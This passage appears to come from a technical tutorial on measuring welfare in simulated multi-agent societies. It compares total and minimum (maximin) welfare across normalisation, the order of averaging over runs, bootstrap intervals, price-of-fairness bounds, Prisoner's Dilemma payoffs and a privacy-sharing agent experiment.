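Calculating total welfare by adding up tons further assumes that an agent's hundredth ton is worth as much as its first. If the evaluator thinks that additional tons matter less to an agent that already has many, a curved scale is more appropriate, and the ranking may depend on how curved it is. With square roots, the totals in the example are 4.24 for X and 4.41 for Y, so Y still ranks higher, but X ranks higher with logarithms. X has the higher minimum in both cases, as it would under any increasing function applied to all agents.

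If the agents have different tasks, there may be no common unit. The evaluator can then rescale each agent's scores by its best and worst attainable outcomes:

normalised score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

Every agent's scores now run from 0 to 1, so it no longer matters whether a designer multiplied an agent's rewards by 0.25 or added 10 to them. Ranking options by the sum of these normalised scores is called relative utilitarianism. The same scores can also be used to calculate the minimum.

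The result depends on which outcomes count as attainable. If X and Y are the only possible societies, agent 1's best outcome is in X and agent 2's is in Y. X becomes (1, 0) and Y becomes (0, 1), so both measures rank them equally. Adding a third society that is worse for both agents breaks the tie, but the direction depends on which one the evaluator adds:

| Third society | X | Y | Total prefers | Minimum prefers |
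|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0.56) | (0.5, 1) | X (1.56 to 1.5) | X (0.56 to 0.5) |
| (1, 4) | (1, 0.2) | (0.33, 1) | Y (1.33 to 1.2) | Y (0.33 to 0.2) |

Arrow objected to relative utilitarianism on the grounds that an option everyone considers the worst can change the order of the options at the top. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that this objection is much weaker if the set of options already includes the worst outcome imaginable for each individual. For a simulation, this means using the rules of the environment to fix every agent's best and worst outcomes before comparing results, and keeping them the same for all societies.

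Even with fixed endpoints, normalisation assumes that all agents are equally well off at their best outcomes and equally badly off at their worst. For example, if one agent's remaining life can range from 0 to 100 steps and another's only from 99 to 100, normalisation treats the second agent's loss of one step as equal to the first agent's death.

Normalisation can also hide the disadvantages that the minimum should reveal. Suppose an agent on a poor allotment eats 4 berries, the most it can, while a neighbour who could eat 20 eats 10. If the worst outcome for both is zero berries, the first agent has a normalised score of 1 and its neighbour has 0.5. The neighbour therefore has the minimum score, although it ate more than twice as much. Normalisation is useful for measuring how far each agent fell short of its own potential, but a common unit is better for checking whether any agent is in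 serious need.

### Testing whether a ranking survives rescaling

An evaluator often has a rough idea of how agents' scales compare but no exact conversion between them. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier work had mostly considered cases where welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. In intermediate cases, the evaluator can specify a range of plausible conversions and keep only the rankings that hold under all of them, though this may leave some pairs of societies unranked.

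In the example, suppose one of agent 2's points is worth k of agent 1's. The total is 4 + 5k in X and 2 + 9k in Y, so it is higher in Y whenever k is above 0.5. The minimum is higher in X whenever k is above 0.4. If the evaluator is confident that k lies between 0.6 and 1.5, the two measures rank X and Y differently throughout that range. If k could be as low as 0.3, neither ranking is reliable. The evaluator can test the zero points in the same way. Adding a constant to agent 1's scores never changes the ranking by total, and it reverses the ranking by minimum only if the constant is more than 3.

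Larger societies need a separate multiplier for each agent. Suppose that each multiplier could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and compare B = (6, 14, 16, 20) with C = (1, 25, 25, 25). Moving from B to C, the first agent loses 5 and the others gain a combined 25. The least favourable multipliers for C double the loss to 10 and halve the gain to 12.5, so C has the higher total throughout the range. B always has the higher minimum. C's minimum is at most the first agent's scaled score, which cannot exceed 2. In B, the first agent's scaled score is six times what it is in C, and every other agent's is at least 7. The rank reversal between B and C is therefore robust to fairly large errors in the scales.

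The minimum's ranking of A = (10, 10, 10, 10) above B is less secure. If the first agent's multiplier is 2, the second's is 0.5 and the others' are 1, A becomes (20, 5, 10, 10) and B becomes (12, 7, 16, 20), so B now has the higher minimum. B's total is higher than A's throughout the same range, so an evaluator with this much uncertainty could rank A and B by the total but not by the minimum.

Choosing the range of multipliers is partly a moral decision. *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Hammond, 2012) opens with a remark that such comparisons are more like judgements of value than statements of verifiable fact. An evaluator can measure how quickly two agents lose health, but has to decide whether a step of life matters equally for both. If the evaluator publishes the multipliers at which each verdict changes, readers who would decide differently can check whether the ranking holds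 under their own multipliers.

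## Estimating both measures from repeated runs

Most of the examples so far give each society a single outcome vector, but a society rarely produces the same scores twice. In the berry harvest, berries start at random locations and the agents act in a new random order at every step. Language-model agents also usually pick their words partly at random. An evaluator therefore has to run each society many times and estimate both measures from the results. Woodgate and colleagues, for example, ran 2,000 test episodes.

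### The order of averaging

The results form a table with a row for each run and a column for each agent. As with scores at successive steps of a run, the order of calculation affects the minimum but not the total. Suppose three societies of two agents each run twice:

| Society | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average of the minima | Minimum of the averages | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
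| Steady | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Fixed | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If an evaluator takes the lowest score in each run and then averages these minima, the steady society ranks above the alternating one. The ranking reverses if the evaluator first averages each agent's scores across runs and then takes the lowest average. The average of the minima also does not distinguish the alternating society, where the agents take turns getting nothing, from the fixed society, where the same agent gets nothing every time.

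The average of the minima is never higher than the minimum of the averages, because no agent scores below the minimum in any run. The two are equal only if the same agent has the lowest score, or ties for it, in every run.

Both versions appear in the literature. Woodgate and colleagues record the lowest experience in each run and then average across runs, while *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the minimum of the agents' expected returns. Researchers who train systems to be fair disagree about which order is right. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that gives 1 point to one of two users, chosen at random, and nothing to the other with a policy that always gives both slightly less than 0.5. They prefer the second policy because they measure welfare within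 each episode before averaging. They argue that if the averaging came first, a policy could count as fair even though it is unfair in every episode.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fairness, because welfare functions of this kind are nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why averaging before applying the welfare function gives a different answer from averaging afterward, but it doesn't show which answer is fair.

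The choice depends partly on what a run represents. If the same agents live through all the runs and keep what they gain, the runs are parts of one long run, and an agent that gets nothing in one can make up for it in another. It is then reasonable to average each agent's scores before taking the minimum. If each run is one way that a single deployment could turn out, the alternating society will leave some agent with nothing whichever run happens, and the good score that agent would have had in a different run doesn't compensate it.

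Averaging by agent is also informative only if "agent 1" stands for something that stays the same across runs, such as an allotment, a role or a particular language model. If four identical agents start in random positions, their long-run averages will all be the same, so the minimum of the averages will approach average welfare, however unequal each run is.

### Fair chances and fair results

Economists and philosophers have debated the same choice for decades. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared giving a prize to one of two people outright with tossing a coin for it. In the version in Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the winner has 4 points and the loser has 0. Somebody ends up with 0 either way, so the average of the minima is always 0. But the coin gives each person an expected score of 2, so the minimum of the averages rises from 0 to 2. Diamond thought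 the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. Judgements about people's prospects are called ex ante, and judgements about final results are called ex post.

Fleurbaey objects that the ex ante view can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. He imagines a climate change that will harm either the low latitudes or the extreme ones, and will make the distribution of well-being much worse in both cases. If nobody knows which regions will suffer, each person's expected well-being may be unchanged, and someone who looks only at that would call the change harmless. The same problem arises with the alternating society, which has the higher minimum of averages even though its minimum is below the steady society's in every run.

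A defender of the ex ante view could reply that both agents have an expected score of 5 in the alternating society and only 4 in the steady one, so both would choose the alternating society. Fleurbaey argues that this kind of agreement depends on ignorance. Once the agents knew who would get nothing, one of them would object.

Averaging the minima also has the odd consequence that the effect of one agent's gamble on the average can depend on how well off an unaffected agent is. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 2 points for certain, and Ann exchanges hers for a coin toss between 4 and 0. Her expected score is still 2 and Bob's score does not change, but the average of the minima falls from 2 to 1. If Bob had 5 points, the average would stay at 2. Fleurbaey acknowledges that this dependence is a difficulty for the kind of ex post rule he favours.

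The total avoids the issue because the order of averaging doesn't affect it. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition, which he interprets in terms of whether welfare is judged before or after uncertainty is resolved. But the total can't reflect Diamond's concern, since it is 4 with or without the coin.

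The philosopher John Broome suggested that if a fair chance has value, that value should be part of each person's utility, but a count of berries or fish does not include it. For a society that will run only once, the average of the minima seems the better default, but an evaluator who cares about fair chances also needs to report who was worst off in each run.

### Larger societies have lower minima

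The expected minimum falls as a society grows, even if nothing else changes, because more agents mean more chances of an unusually low score. If scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum of n agents lies m(n) × σ below the mean, where

m(n) = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula gives the expected highest value because any of the n agents could be the one at x, and the other n − 1 must all be below it. By symmetry, the expected lowest value is as far below the mean as the expected highest value is above it.

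*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) gives m(n) as 1.03 for four agents. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest values, which is twice m(n). The last row below uses an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

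| Agents | m(n) | Expected minimum if the mean is 10 and σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 |

Average welfare is 10 in every row. All the agents in the first and third societies face the same distribution of scores, but an evaluator who compared the two societies' minima might conclude that the larger one treats its worst-off agents badly.

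The effect is weaker when agents' fortunes rise and fall together, as they do when a shared fishery collapses. If every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ ≥ 0, the distance shrinks to m(n) × σ × √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

To compare societies of different sizes, an evaluator can draw random groups of the smaller size from the larger society and average their minima. Suppose a society of four agents has a minimum score of 3, and a society of six has scores of 2, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The larger society has the lower minimum, 2. But of its 15 possible groups of four, 10 have a minimum of 2, four have a minimum of 6 and one has a minimum of 8, so the average is about 3.5. This method corrects for the larger society having more chances to include a low score, but not for real effects of size, such as more agents competing for the same berries.

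### Bias in the minimum of averages

Averages from a limited number of runs contain some error, and the agent with the lowest average is likely to be one whose error was negative. The lowest observed average therefore tends to be too low. Suppose every agent has a true average of 10, with independent normal scores and a standard deviation of 5 between runs. The expected estimates of the minimum are:

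| Runs | Standard error of each average | 4 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 8.97 | 7.49 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 9.49 | 8.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 9.88 | 9.72 |

The correct answer is 10 in every case. The bias is largest when agents have similar averages and nearly disappears when one agent is clearly worse off than the rest. The bias can therefore make an equal society look worse than it is, especially if its scores vary a lot between runs. Using the same number of runs for every society helps, but it does not remove the penalty for variable scores.

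As a check, the evaluator can split the runs, using half to identify the agent with the lowest average and the other half to estimate that agent's average. This estimate tends to be too high, because the evaluator sometimes picks an agent that is not really the worst off. If the split estimate and the ordinary one are close, the bias is probably small.

The average of the minima does not have this problem if the evaluator measures scores exactly, as with a count of berries. If the scores are error-prone ratings, the lowest rating in each run tends to be too low, and more runs will not correct this. The evaluator has to rate each run several times and average each agent's ratings before taking the minimum.

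### Intervals and the bootstrap

Evaluators often use the bootstrap to express uncertainty. They draw a new sample of runs from the observed ones, with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval. Evaluators should draw whole runs, not individual agents' scores, because agents in the same run affect one another. If the agents were trained, evaluators should also repeat the training, since 2,000 episodes with one set of trained agents cannot show how much results vary between training runs.

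The bootstrap normally works well for average total welfare and for the average of the minima, because both are means over runs, but it can fail for extremes. *moonboot* (2024), a paper about a statistical software package, gives the standard example of using the largest observation to estimate the upper limit of a uniform distribution. The equivalent here is using the lowest score in any run to estimate how badly an agent could ever do. No bootstrap sample can contain a score below the lowest one observed, and about 63% of large samples contain that score, so the interval provides almost no information about worse outcomes.

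Bootstrap intervals for the minimum of the averages are least trustworthy in the most equal societies, where agents' averages are tied or nearly tied. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals for the largest of several probabilities, which is the mirror image of this problem. In small and moderate samples, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. According to *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020), which studies a related problem with both minima and maxima, the bootstrap is reliable if the means are far enough apart.

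One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which resamples fewer runs than the evaluator observed and rescales the result. *moonboot* provides software for it. A simpler but more cautious method starts with an interval for each agent's average. For 95% confidence with four agents, each interval needs 98.75% confidence, so that the chance that any of them misses its true average is at most 5%. The lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits then form an interval for the minimum.

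For example, if the averages are 9.2, 9.5, 10.4 and 12.0, each with a standard error of 0.5, each interval extends about 1.25 points above and below its average. The interval for the minimum runs from 7.95 to 10.45. This interval is valid even if agents are tied or their scores are correlated, but it becomes wide when there are many agents.

Intervals are worth reporting even alongside significance tests because they show how large a difference might be. Woodgate and colleagues include significance tests, but Woodgate and Ajmeri's study of several ethical principles does not.

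### Minima near zero

In some environments, almost every society has a minimum near zero. If each agent independently has a 20% chance of ending with nothing, at least one agent ends with nothing in 59% of runs with four agents and 89% of runs with ten. This floor effect can hide large differences between societies. Suppose two societies have 100 agents each, and each agent's independent chance of ending with nothing is 5% in the first society and 2% in the second. The minimum is zero in 99% of runs in the first and 87% in the second, although the first leaves 2.5 times as many agents with nothing on average.

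Giving dead agents a score of zero makes floor effects more common. Besides survival times, the evaluator can report how many agents reach zero, or use the average score of a worst-off fraction of agents instead of only the lowest score.

If the minimum is zero in every run, the bootstrap interval is 0 to 0, which looks like certainty. But after 30 such runs, the true share of runs with a positive minimum could still be nearly 10%. Rare disasters can also be missed, since an event that happens in one run out of 20 has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 runs.

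### What to report

A reader can check most of these problems if the evaluator reports the following:

1. **The outcome vectors.** Publishing every run's vector is best. For large societies, quantiles such as the 1st, 10th and 50th percentiles are a practical substitute.
2. **Both measures, with intervals.** The report should state whether the minimum is an average of minima or a minimum of averages, and give both if the agents have lasting roles.
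3. **The numbers of agents, runs and separately trained societies.** Any standard deviation also needs an explanation, because variation between runs, agents and time steps are different things.
4. **How often the minimum was at its floor,** and how many agents were there.
5. **How often each agent was worst off.**

Fleurbaey's version of leximin for uncertain outcomes gives a compact summary. It sorts the scores in each run, then averages the lowest scores across runs, the second-lowest scores and so on. Suppose a society produces B = (6, 14, 16, 20) in half its runs and the reverse, (20, 16, 14, 6), in the other half. Averaging by rank gives (6, 14, 16, 20). The first entry is the average minimum, and the entries add up to the average total of 56. Averaging by agent gives (13, 15, 15, 13), which also adds up to 56 but does not show that each run leaves one agent with only 6 points.

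Averaging by rank does not show which agent is worst off. In this example, the first and last agents are each worst off in half the runs. If the first agent had been worst off in every run, the average by rank would be the same, but the evaluator would have reason to look for a lasting disadvantage, such as a poor allotment or a weaker model. Four interchangeable agents should each be worst off in about a quarter of the runs, so an agent that comes last in 70 of 100 runs is probably not just unlucky.

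## Working out when the two measures rank societies differently

Some rank reversals come from noise or mismatched scales. Others remain however carefully an evaluator measures, because one society really has a higher total but a lower minimum. From the outcome vectors, an evaluator can tell whether such a reversal is possible and how much total welfare they would give up by choosing the society with the higher minimum.

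### When the measures cannot conflict

If every agent does at least as well in society v as in society u, neither measure can rank u above v. The agent with the lowest score in v scores no higher in u, so u's minimum cannot be higher than v's. The total in u cannot be higher either, because no agent scores higher there.

A reversal therefore needs both losers and winners. Suppose v has the higher total and u has the higher minimum. The worst-off agent in v scores less than anyone does in u, so it loses in the move from u to v. Since the total rises, the winners together must gain more than the losers lose. In the move from B to C, for example, one agent loses 5 points and the other three gain 25.

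Because neither measure depends on which agent has which score, an evaluator can sort each society's scores before comparing them. Moving from (2, 9) to (10, 3) lowers the second agent's score by 6 points. But the sorted scores are (2, 9) and (3, 10), so both measures rank the second society higher.

Endriss and Maudet describe a broader test called Lorenz domination. The evaluator sorts each society's scores from lowest to highest and adds them up one at a time. One society Lorenz dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The first running total is the minimum and the last is total welfare, so the dominated society cannot rank higher on either measure.

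In one example, two agents have nothing and a third holds two items that are together worth 10 to it. Giving each of the first two the item it prefers changes the scores from (0, 0, 10) to (6, 6, 0). The third agent loses everything, but the running totals, added from the lowest score up, change from 0, 0, 10 to 0, 6, 12. The total rises from 10 to 12, and the minimum is still 0.

With two agents, the running totals of the sorted scores are just the minimum and the total. If two societies' sorted scores differ, then either the two measures rank the societies in opposite orders or one society Lorenz-dominates the other. In larger societies, both measures can favor the same society even though it doesn't Lorenz-dominate the other and most agents are worse off in it. Moving from (2, 8, 8, 8, 8) to (3, 3, 3, 3, 25) raises the minimum from 2 to 3 and the total from 34 to 37, but three of the five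 agents lose 5 points each.

### The frontier of attainable outcomes

A designer who can still change a society has more than two outcome vectors to choose from. Economists call the set of all attainable vectors the utility possibility set. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, credit Paul Samuelson with first describing a planner's problem as a choice from this set. The set's frontier consists of the vectors that allow no further Pareto improvement.

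With two agents, the frontier is easy to draw on a graph with one agent's score on each axis. Vectors with the same total lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. Under the utilitarian rule, the best point is the last attainable one this line touches as it moves outward. Under maximin, the best point is where the frontier meets the upward diagonal, on which both agents have the same score. If they never meet, the same agent is worse off all along the frontier, and the best point under maximin is the one where that agent's score is highest.

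*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) gives an example in which two agents divide one unit each of two resources. An agent's score is the square root of the total amount it receives, so the attainable scores satisfy u1² + u2² ≤ 2 and the frontier is a quarter circle. Maximizing the minimum score and maximizing the total score both lead to an even split, with scores of (1, 1).

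The choices separate if one agent gets more out of the same resources. Suppose agent 1's score is twice the square root of what it receives:

| Rule | Agent 1's share of the resources | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 80% | (2.53, 0.63) | 3.16 |
| Maximin | 20% | (1.26, 1.26) | 2.53 |

The utilitarian rule gives more to the agent that benefits more from each unit, while maximin gives more to the other agent to make up for its disadvantage.

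Even when the two measures rank two societies differently, a designer may not have to choose between the two goals. Endriss and Maudet discuss what they call 0-1 scenarios, in which each item is worth either 1 or 0 to each agent. Suppose agent 1 wants all three available items and agent 2 wants only the first. Giving everything to agent 1 produces (3, 0). Giving agent 1 the second item and agent 2 the other two produces (1, 1), which has a higher minimum but a lower total. Giving agent 2 only the first item and agent 1 the other two produces (2, 1), which has both the higher total and the higher minimum.

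But (1, 1) is not on the frontier, because agent 2 holds an item that it doesn't want. Passing that item to agent 1 produces (2, 1), which has the highest attainable minimum and total. A 0-1 scenario always has an allocation like this. The designer can start with any allocation that has the highest minimum and pass each unwanted item to an agent that wants it. This maximizes the total without harming any agent. An evaluator should therefore check whether the society with the higher minimum is wasting something before treating a reversal as a moral dilemma.

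### A Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator exploits it. Suppose the exploiter gets 10 points and the exploited agent gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 and mutual defection gives each 1. An agent gets more points by defecting whatever the other does (10 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects), but both agents get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

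| Outcome | Scores | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| Exploitation | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The total is highest under exploitation and the minimum is highest under mutual cooperation. To state the general condition, let T be the exploiter's payoff, S the exploited agent's payoff and R each agent's payoff from mutual cooperation. S is always below R in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so maximin always prefers cooperation to exploitation. The utilitarian rule prefers exploitation when

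T + S > 2R.

With R = 4 and S = 0, the two measures rank cooperation and exploitation differently when T is above 8. If the exploiter got only 6 points, both measures would rank cooperation higher. The same is true of the widely used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because exploitation gives a total of 5 + 0 = 5 and cooperation gives 3 + 3 = 6. An evaluator who tests agents only on games with these payoffs will never see the two measures rank cooperation and exploitation differently.

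The two measures can still rank exploitation and mutual defection differently. Maximin ranks mutual defection higher because each agent's payoff from it, P, is greater than S, even though the total is only 2. The utilitarian rule ranks exploitation higher when T + S > 2P, which is true for both sets of payoffs.

A single case of exploitation can sharply lower the minimum. Suppose 100 agents play in 50 separate pairs and every pair cooperates. If one pair switches to exploitation, the total rises only from 400 to 402, but the minimum falls from 4 to 0. If the other 49 pairs also switch, the total rises to 500 and the minimum stays at 0.

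If the game repeats, the agents can take turns exploiting each other. Each then averages (T + S)/2 per round, which is 5 points here, compared with R, or 4 points, from constant cooperation. Taking turns gives the higher average exactly when T + S > 2R, the same condition that creates the reversal. Both measures then rank taking turns higher if the evaluator averages each agent's payoffs over the rounds and takes the lower average as the minimum. If the evaluator instead takes the lower payoff in each round and averages those, taking turns scores 0 and cooperation scores 4, so the reversal remains.

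### The price of fairness

How much total welfare can a designer lose by choosing the highest minimum? Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the share of the maximum total that is lost:

price of fairness = (maximum total − total under the fair rule) / maximum total.

They prove an upper limit on this price under three conditions:

1. No agent's score can be negative.
2. Every agent has the same best attainable score, which is above zero.
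3. The set of attainable vectors is compact and convex. Compact means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Convex means that if two vectors are attainable, every weighted average of them is too.

With n agents, the price is then at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Agents | Largest possible loss of total welfare |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 44.4% |
| 10 | 66.9% |
| 100 | 96.1% |

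Bertsimas and colleagues state the result for leximin, which they call max-min fairness. The proof relies only on every agent getting at least the highest attainable minimum, so the limit also holds for maximin.

Each agent's scores are scaled so that its best is 1, and φ is the highest attainable minimum. Under maximin, each of the n agents has at least φ, so the total is at least nφ. The remaining step is to find how high the maximum total can be.

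No attainable vector gives every agent more than φ. Because the set of attainable vectors is convex, the agents can therefore be given nonnegative weights that sum to 1, such that the weighted average of their scores never exceeds φ. No weight can be more than φ, because the agent with that weight can reach a score of 1, which would push the weighted average above φ.

The weighted average is thus always at least 1 − φ below 1. Each point by which an agent falls short of its best score lowers the average by at most φ, so the agents must together fall short by at least (1 − φ)/φ points. The maximum total is therefore at most

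n − (1 − φ)/φ = n + 1 − 1/φ.

Maximin achieves at least nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ) of the maximum total. This bound is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives an example with three agents that reaches the limit exactly. The group repeatedly chooses between two activities. The first is worth 1 to agents 1 and 2 and nothing to agent 3. The second is worth 1 to agent 3 and nothing to the others. If the group spends a share x of its time on the first activity, the agents' average scores are (x, x, 1 − x) and the total is 1 + x.

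| Time on the first activity | Average scores | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Half | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian rule assigns all the time to the first activity, because each hour there benefits two agents instead of one. Maximin divides the time equally and loses a quarter of the total, the most it can lose with three agents. Caiata and colleagues favour the middle row because they give each agent control over a third of the time, and agents 1 and 2 both choose the first activity.

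Bertsimas and colleagues use a communication network to show that the loss can reach the limit in larger groups too. In a network with three links in a row, three users each need a different link and two users each need all three. Serving only the three single-link users produces a total of 3. Maximin gives all five users a rate of one-third, for a total of about 1.67 and a loss of 44.4%. The loss is large because each long connection takes capacity from three short ones. In the same kind of network with 50 links and 99 users, maximin would reduce the total from 50 to 1.98.

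These are worst cases, and maximin doesn't always reduce total welfare. If each of 12 berries is worth 1 to any agent, the total is 12 however the agents divide them.

### Where the limit does not apply

Convexity is the condition that simulations most easily break. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, choosing cooperation over exploitation loses 20% of total welfare, more than the 11.1% limit for two agents. The limit does not apply because a single round has only four possible outcomes, and the agents can't reach points between them.

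If the set of possible scores is not convex, maximin can lose almost all of the total. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two agents who can either give everything to one of them, for scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1), or split the resources and get a small score ε each. If ε is 0.05, maximin chooses the split and loses 90% of the total. If the agents could take turns receiving everything, they would average 0.5 each and lose nothing. Taking turns makes the set of average scores convex, so the limit on the loss can apply to the minimum of the agents' averages. An evaluator who averages the minimum score from each round would still choose the split, because when the agents take turns, one of them scores 0 in every round.

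Maximin can also greatly reduce total welfare when agents' best possible scores are unequal. Suppose two agents share a machine. With all of the machine's time, agent 1 would score 100 and agent 2 would score 1. Maximin gives agent 2 about 99% of the time, so that both score about 0.99. The total is then 1.98, which is 98% less than the 100 reached by giving agent 1 all the time.

Bertsimas and colleagues have a second theorem for unequal best scores, but it assumes that the designer first divides each agent's score by that agent's best attainable score. Maximin then gives each agent half the time, which produces scores of (50, 0.5) on the original scale and a loss of 49.5%. The theorem multiplies the share of the total that maximin is sure to keep by the ratio of the average best score to the largest, which here limits the loss to about 55%. Normalising reduces the loss, but agent 2 gets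 0.5 points instead of 0.99.

The percentage also depends on where zero is. In the example with two activities, adding 1 point to every score changes the totals to 5 and 4.5, so the loss is 10% instead of 25%. Subtracting half a point from every original score changes the totals to 0.5 and 0, a loss of 100%. The difference is 0.5 points in all three cases.

An alternative that does not depend on the zero point is to divide the fall in the total by the rise in the minimum:

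| Choice | Rise in the minimum | Fall in the total | Points of total lost per point of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation instead of exploitation | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Equal time instead of the first activity only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Society B instead of C | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Splitting instead of giving everything to one agent (ε = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 |

This figure works for any rank reversal between societies of the same size, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing the frontier. The price of fairness, by contrast, compares the best attainable societies under each rule. Two simulated societies may both be well below the frontier, so the one with the higher minimum may have a low total because its agents learned poorly, not because protecting the worst-off agent required it.

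### What each rule can sacrifice

When the three conditions hold, maximin always preserves part of the total welfare, but the utilitarian rule may leave nothing for the worst-off agent. In the example with two activities, the utilitarian rule gives agent 3 a score of 0, although every agent could have had 0.5. The utilitarian rule therefore loses 100% of the minimum experience, while maximin loses 25% of the total welfare.

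With two agents whose best scores are equal, the utilitarian rule can leave one at zero only through a tie. If (1, 0) has the highest total, then (0, 1) and all the averages between them, including (0.5, 0.5), have the same total. The designer could therefore choose the even split without lowering the total. With three agents, (1, 1, 0) may have a strictly higher total than any alternative, so there would be no tie to break.

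Bertsimas and colleagues (2012) studied a family of rules that runs from maximizing total welfare to maximizing the minimum, and measured how much of the total and of the minimum each rule can lose. A parameter α sets how strongly a rule avoids inequality, with α = 0 for the utilitarian rule and higher values for rules closer to maximin. In the worst case, a rule preserves a share of the best attainable minimum on the order of n^(−1/α), where n is the number of agents. With two or more agents, this share approaches zero as α approaches 0.

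The share of the maximum total that maximin guarantees also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 agents, maximin may preserve only about 4% of the maximum. If every agent's best score is 1, the total under maximin is at least 1, because the agents could take turns at their best outcomes and average 1/n each. For a large society, that lower limit may be a small fraction of the total the agents could have had.

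## Reading results from simulated societies of norm-following and learning agents

The limits on how much maximin can reduce total welfare are worst cases and do not show how often the two measures disagree in practice. Three experiments with simulated agents report both measures. Nirav Ajmeri co-authored all three, so they are not independent tests. Agents calculate which action to take in the 2020 experiment and learn from rewards in the two from 2025.

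### Choosing actions by a mixed score

Ajmeri and colleagues simulated 580 phone agents that decide who may see their users' locations: everyone, friends, companions or nobody. They based the users' preferences on a survey of 58 university students, who said how they felt about privacy and whom they would tell in situations such as a graduation, a night hike or a visit to a bar with a fake ID. Each student's answers supplied the preferences for ten agents.

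An Elessar agent considers four values (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security) for everyone its decision affects. For each person and value, it calculates how far an option falls short of the best one available:

shortfall = weight × (best − actual) / (best − worst)

The weight is how much that person cares about the value. The agent adds up all the shortfalls to get S, the summed distance from the ideal, and records the largest one as R, the worst single regret. It then rescales S and R to run from 0 to 1 across the options and combines them:

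Q = k × rescaled S + (1 − k) × rescaled R

The option with the lowest Q wins, unless the scores are very close. Raising k shifts weight from the worst regret to the group as a whole.

In one example, with k = 0.5, a student called Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank enjoys sharing his location and has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed. Harold cares most about privacy.

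| Who is told | Frank's shortfalls | Harold's shortfalls | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling only Grace wins because no single shortfall is larger than 2. But Frank's three shortfalls under that option (2 for pleasure, 2 for recognition and 1 for security) add up to 5. If the agent added up each person's shortfalls before looking for the largest, the worst regret would be 5 for telling only Grace and 4 for telling everyone, so telling everyone would win on both parts of the score. Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as the worst regret of any individual, but their formula uses the worst regret on any one value, which can favour a different option.

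They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies in a society with mixed attitudes to privacy and in three others, whose users were mostly cautious, mostly conscientious or mostly casual about it. The table gives the results for the mixed and casual societies. The average is the users' mean utility, and the minimum is the lowest utility any user received in each interaction, averaged over all interactions.

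| Strategy | Average, mixed | Minimum, mixed | Average, casual | Minimum, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 1.383 | −0.667 |
| Follow the agent's own user | 1.226 | −1.138 | 1.331 | −1.030 |
| Share as little as possible | 1.065 | −1.554 | 1.229 | −1.378 |
| Majority vote | 1.276 | −1.154 | 1.387 | −0.921 |

Elessar had the highest minimum in all four societies and the highest average in three. In the casual society, majority voting had a slightly higher average, so the two measures rank these strategies in opposite orders. Choosing Elessar over majority voting there lowers average utility by 0.004 points and raises the minimum by 0.254. Such reversals occur in only three of the 24 pairs of strategies across the four societies. The other two are between majority voting and following the agent's own user.

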